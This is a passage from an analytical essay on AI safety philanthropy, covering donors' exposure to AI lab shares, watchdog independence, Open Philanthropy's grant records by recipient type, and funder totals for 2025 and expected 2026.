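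| | *s* = 0.25 | *s* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets after the fall | $8 billion | $4 billion |
| Next year's budget at 10% | $800 million | $400 million |
| Left for new grants (previously $500 million) | $300 million | nothing, and $100 million short |

In the milder case, the funder loses a fifth of its assets but cuts new grants by two-fifths. In the worse case, it has to break promises or sell shares at the bottom of the market. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds only Anthropic shares so far, so its *s* is 1 and an 80% fall in the share price would reduce $70 billion to $14 billion.

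The 80% fall is illustrative, but people in the field take the possibility seriously. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) asked how likely the leading labs were to suffer a drop of that size within two years. One respondent reported that Claude put the chance at 10%, but said their own guess would have been higher. Both are guesses, and Claude is made by one of the labs in question. Chen also suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz, like the lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation, were heavily exposed to AI.

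If Chen is right, having several funders protects a charity less than it seems to. Having four equal donors helps a group if one of them changes his mind, but hardly at all if AI shares crash. If each donor held three-quarters of their wealth in those shares, all four would lose 60% in the same month.

One reply to Chen was that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding is less valuable if AI has slowed down. That is reasonable if the shares fall because the technology stops improving, but a lab's shares can also collapse while AI keeps advancing, for example if a cheaper competitor takes its customers or the government shuts it down. On 23 November, Anthropic's shares fell while the Nasdaq index rose about 6%, a very small example of one company's price moving separately from the industry's. A serious accident would be the worst case, since it could cut the value of the shares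 just when the public most needed independent investigators.

### Who pays the people who check the labs

Stan worries about who pays for scrutiny of the labs, as well as how much money it gets. Donors with Anthropic shares could influence a group that tests Anthropic's models without asking it to be lenient. Its director will know that a damaging report could shrink next year's donations, and that some of the donors' friends still work at the company. She may publish the report anyway, but she would be taking a risk that she wouldn't take by praising the company.

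Selling the shares early is the simplest remedy. A donor-advised fund can then hold the proceeds in bonds or other companies. Broad stock market funds offer only partial protection against a fall in AI shares because they own many AI companies. Tallinn's argument about timing gives a funder that has to respond to rapid progress a reason to keep some AI shares, but it doesn't apply to a group of inspectors who need their salaries whatever the share price.

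Donors could also give watchdogs an endowment, a lump sum that they invest and live on. At a 5% payout, a group that spends $20 million a year would need $400 million. That was once an impossible request, but it is less than 0.4% of the founders' pledge at the listing price. The group would no longer have to please its donors, but they would lose their easiest way to close it if it did poor work. An AI watchdog living on AI shares would also be a very clear example of what Collins, DeVaan and colleagues (2026) complain about in *Gilded Giving 2026*, which is that large donors often invest endowments against their own institutions' missions.

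Donors with no stake in AI would avoid the problem altogether, but there are fewer of them each year as the largest new fortunes come from the labs. Governments can do some of this work. Canada and Germany are funding Bengio's LawZero, and Britain runs an institute for testing models. Government money doesn't depend directly on Anthropic's share price, but a government that hopes AI companies will bring jobs and tax revenue also has reason to be lenient with them.

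## What the grant records show

Open Philanthropy's published grants, which list the recipient, amount and month of each award, partly show AI risk money moving from academia to companies and government. Policy groups received far more money over time, and universities' share fell far below its 2016 level. But universities received more dollars in later years than at the start, and OpenAI is the only leading lab that appears with a large grant.

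### Sorting the grants

Open Philanthropy records a grant's full amount when it makes the award, even if it pays the recipient over five years. One large award can therefore make giving look much higher that year than in the years when the recipient spends the money. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey updated in January 2025, gives this as the reason Open Philanthropy's yearly totals vary so much.

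The totals also depend on whether policy research at universities counts as academic or policy work. The $55 million for CSET in 2019 went to Georgetown University, but Open Philanthropy listed it among grants for better training and advice on AI governance. The table below treats governance work as policy wherever it happens. Sorting by type of institution instead would make Open Philanthropy's largest AI grant up to 2023 an academic one. The CSET grant was a sixth of the $330 million that Campos and Schiff report for all years to 2023, so its classification matters more than most of the trends people argue about.

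| Recipient | 2016 | 2017 | 2022 | Ten grants, October 2024 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | $5.6M (85%) | $4.8M (11%) | $14.6M (20%) | $7.2M (65%) |
| Independent research groups | $0.5M (8%) | $4.2M (10%) | $24.0M (33%) | $0.1M (1%) |
| Labs | none | $30.0M (69%) | none | none |
| Policy | none identified | $1.5M (4%) | $11.5M (16%) | $3.3M (30%) |
| Training | none identified | none identified | $7.7M (11%) | $0.5M (4%) |
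| Mixed or unclassified | $0.5M (8%) | $2.7M (6%) | $14.5M (20%) | none |
| Total | $6.6M | $43.2M | $72.3M | $11.0M |

The university figure for 2016 is a single grant, which started Russell's centre at Berkeley. In 2017 the OpenAI grant made up more than two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's total. Without it, that year's awards come to $13.2 million, still double the 2016 total.

Universities received more grants in 2017, but smaller ones. FHI received $1,995,425, according to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Good Ventures' *Grants Database* lists $1,450,016 for safety research at Berkeley, and Good Ventures also records $1,337,600 to support Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford. The unclassified $2.7 million includes the grant to Bengio's group in Montreal, so universities probably received more than in 2016. But even if all $2.7 million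 went to universities, their share fell from 85% to 17%. Without the OpenAI grant, the same money would have been 57% of the total, so that grant accounts for more than half of the fall.

Open Philanthropy awarded OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Counting only the first instalment lowers OpenAI's share of the 2017 total to 43%. But the same method would also reduce the Berkeley centre's grant to $1.1 million a year, so it doesn't settle whether funding simply moved from academic research to AI companies.

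### Spending before the shift

The grant records also leave out work that others paid for. According to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, the Centre for Effective Altruism estimated in 2017 that the whole field would spend about $9 million that year. In the budgets behind that estimate, the universities' share of spending rises from 28% in 2015 to 44% in 2016 and 52% in 2017, while safety teams inside AI companies account for about a fifth to a quarter each year.

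Academia's share rose from 28% to 52%, and the rise lasted until at least the year in which donors are said to have turned away from it. Most of the increase came from FLI's competition and from new or growing centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley. Several of the 2017 budgets were forecasts or guesses, and the field was so small that a difference of $100,000 noticeably changes the shares. But the budgets would have to be badly wrong for academia's share to have fallen.

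In 2014, the field consisted of FHI, with $0.8 million, and MIRI, with $0.95 million. The academic share was 46% if FHI, a philosophy institute, counts as academic. Whether the field started in academia therefore depends on how two organisations are classified.

### The years after OpenAI

MIRI received its $7.7 million in 2020, about twice that year's grants for AI governance ($1.5 million) and Open Philanthropy's new class of AI fellows ($2.3 million) combined. These were not all of the 2020 grants, so they can't be used to calculate each type's share of funding. But three years after the OpenAI grant, one of the largest awards still went to independent theorists, even though the field had supposedly moved away from them.

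By 2022, independent research organisations were the largest group in the table, with a third of the money. Redwood Research received $10.7 million and the Center for AI Safety $5.2 million. If money moved out of universities, most of it went to independent organisations. They can hire without a faculty's permission and pay more than a doctoral stipend.

In 2022, MIT received $13.3 million for research on trends in AI and their effects, which was 91% of the university total. The universities' share of funding that year is uncertain because the table's mixed category is a single $14.5 million entry for a bundle of alignment projects using deep learning. Their share was between 20% and 40%, depending on how much of that money went to professors.

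The groups also overlap somewhat. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative is a nonprofit that helps university researchers, partly by handling tasks their universities do slowly. The table counts the $1.1 million it received in 2022 to work with Russell's centre as independent research. The table counts the AI fellowship as training, although its fellows were doctoral students at universities.

The total for training is probably too low as well. In 2022 Open Philanthropy gave 80,000 Hours $4.25 million and BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, $2 million. Both grants came from a programme for growing effective altruism, so they don't appear among the AI grants. Including them would raise the training total from $7.7 million to about $14 million, though neither organisation worked only on AI.

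### Policy grew before ChatGPT

Open Philanthropy's grants for AI governance were already increasing rapidly before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They nearly tripled from $3.6 million in 2021 to $10.3 million in 2022, then grew by less than 80% to $18.4 million in 2023. These figures use a slightly narrower definition of AI governance than the table's. Campos and Schiff also describe a rapid increase in these grants, but they place it after ChatGPT's release, when they say the movement shifted much of its focus to policy.

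The largest policy grants of 2022 were $4.8 million in July to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and $2.7 million in March to Rethink Priorities for AI governance research. Open Philanthropy evidently decided to spend more on policy before the public took an interest. CSET's $55 million grant came even earlier and exceeds the combined governance awards of 2018, 2020, 2021, 2022 and 2023.

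Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety in 2023, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Governance's share rose from 16% in 2022 to roughly 40%, partly because total spending fell. The $16 million that went to RAND was probably most of the governance spending. Technical research still received more than governance, around $24.6 million. The independent research groups Epoch, the Center for AI Safety, EleutherAI and FAR.AI received about $14 million between them.

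Universities also got some philanthropic money through a government agency, which a list of grants by recipient would not show as academic funding. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for academic safety research over 2023 and 2024, and Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of it.

The last column of the table covers too few grants to show that funding is returning to universities. Good Ventures lists ten consecutive AI grants over those five months, five of them to universities, including $3.6 million for MIT and $1.7 million for the University of Maryland. The five grants dated 2025 total $7.1 million, under 2% of what Coefficient Giving gave that year, and one large award to a nonprofit would sharply reduce the universities' share.

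Much of the grant-funded work at universities now serves AI companies and regulators, a shift that a count of university grants would miss. Maryland's grant paid for a test of how well language models carry out cyberattacks, and Friedrich Schiller University in Jena got $829,000 for a test of their skill in analytical chemistry. In 2024, about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's $28 million in technical grants went to evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do. AI companies use such tests to decide whether a model is safe to release, and governments need them to write rules that refer to dangerous abilities.

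### What funders gave in 2025 and may give in 2026

A 2026 bulletin for people seeking AI safety grants lists eleven funders and gives the best available totals for their funding. It doesn't break the money down by type of recipient, so it doesn't show how much went to universities.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
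| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $10M | $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $4M |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3M | $3M |
| Total | $554M | $1,793M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

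(The bulletin has only one annual figure each for the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, so the table uses it for both years.)

Coefficient Giving gave $400 million in 2025, more than Open Philanthropy had given to the field in all the years to 2023, a period of about eight years. The comparison may slightly overstate the difference, because the 2025 figure covers published grants from two funds, one of which is for catastrophic risks in general, and the older figure leaves out some training. But no plausible correction would close the gap.

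Most of the growth came from making more grants. The average grant in earlier years was $1.67 million, which implies about 200 AI grants in total over those years. In 2025 Coefficient Giving made 226, averaging $1.8 million. By March 2026 the page for its main AI fund showed more than 480 grants since the programme began, according to a copy kept by Longterm Wiki.

Coefficient Giving gave around $1 billion in 2025 to all its causes, including malaria, farm animals, science and AI. If the forecast of $1 billion for 2026 is right, the organisation will give about as much to AI risk alone this year.

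Most of the other 2026 figures are educated guesses. Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, reported a running total that rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. The bulletin doubles that increase to estimate the full year, which could be far off because donors rarely give at an even rate. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate of how much of its planned $1 billion in total giving might go to AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's figure is the midpoint of its planned range of $20–40 million. BlueDot's is based on its intention to give ten times the $400,000 it granted earlier.

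The Long-Term Future Fund's row is out of date because its managers are replacing it with a new fund (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). Since 2017, the old fund has made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million. They averaged about $43,000 and went mostly to individuals and very small projects. Losing a fund like this hardly changes the total, but it matters a lot to people who need small grants, such as six months' salary.

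### Counting the same dollar twice

Some of these funders give money to each other. If Coefficient Giving gives BlueDot $1 million and BlueDot passes it on to researchers, both organisations report $1 million in grants. The table then shows a total of $2 million, although the researchers received only $1 million. Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, is also one of the first donors to Lightcone Commons. The Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants through Manifund.

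*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* dealt with this double counting by subtracting Open Philanthropy's gifts to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made up about 40% of that fund's income in 2022. The bulletin doesn't subtract such gifts, but it warns that some money is counted more than once and says this shouldn't change the broad picture. That seems right, because the five funds most likely to be passing on other funders' money expect to give a combined $43 million in 2026, or 2.4% of the total.

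Longview's $350 million is the only entry large enough to matter. If all of it and all of the $43 million already appeared elsewhere, the total would fall to $1.4 billion and Coefficient Giving's share would rise to 71%. That is surely too extreme, because Longview works with donors who don't otherwise appear. Still, the apparent fall in Coefficient Giving's share from 72% to 56% depends heavily on one extrapolation and one guess about the OpenAI Foundation.

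The table also leaves out some grants. FLI's grants to other charities in 2025 would put it ahead of Schmidt Sciences. Coefficient Giving makes some grants that it doesn't publish, and the bulletin has no figure for them.

### Were grants to labs an exception?

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was an exception. It makes up 9% of the funder's AI grant money to 2023, and without it the share for labs is close to zero. The closest thing to another lab grant in the 2022 list is $457,380 for Conjecture, a London AI start-up, to host part of the MATS training programme. Conjecture received another $245,000 for the same purpose in 2023. EleutherAI received $2.6 million that year for interpretability, after it had stopped trying to build the largest open models.

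After 2017, AI risk donors still put money into labs, but by buying shares. None of the $124 million in Anthropic's first round appears in a grant list, so someone relying on the lists would wrongly conclude that donors had lost interest in companies. Campos and Schiff are therefore right that donors sought influence through industry, but only one grant supports their claim.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that received Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, is now expected to give $250 million itself, more than eight times the size of that grant.

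Grant lists are also nearly useless for studying influence through people. When Karnofsky and Carlsmith moved to Anthropic, their old employer and their new one exchanged no money. Grant lists also omit political donations, which go through other organisations and appear in other filings. Super PACs on the safety side spent $44.4 million on the 2026 elections, more than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave in 2025, though some of the super PACs' money came from labs and unions. A count of policy grants excludes this spending and so understates the move toward government.

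It also leaves out money from governments and investors. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute, more than twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023. Investors seeking a profit have put about $268 million into AI safety start-ups. Universities' share of all this money may be quite different from their share of Open Philanthropy's spending.

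### Compared with one lab

The largest gap is the AI companies' safety budgets, because the companies don't publish them in a form that outsiders can compare. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates these budgets for 2023 by multiplying the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubling the result to cover taxes, offices, computing and other costs. The estimated total for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture is $32 million, with a range of $19 million to $54 million.

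That was about two-thirds of what Open Philanthropy spent in the same year. The estimate assumes that total costs are twice wages, based on the tax returns of MIRI and Redwood, where the ratios were 1.6 and 3.3. It is probably too low, because neither organization trains frontier models, and lab researchers use far more computing than a nonprofit can afford. It is also hard to decide which work to count, since a team that stops a model from helping with cyberattacks reduces risk but also makes a product that banks will buy.

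Total spending is easier to compare. Fortune reported that Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, so its costs were about $17.6 billion, or $191 million a day. Everything the eleven funders gave in 2025 would cover three days of those costs, and everything they are expected to give in 2026 would cover a little over nine.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy's AI awards totaled more than OpenAI spent that year. A single foundation could then fund a large part of a leading lab's work and ask for a vote on its board in return. No donor could do that with a grant now. Even the $1.8 billion that funders are expected to give this year would not be enough if it all went to one company.
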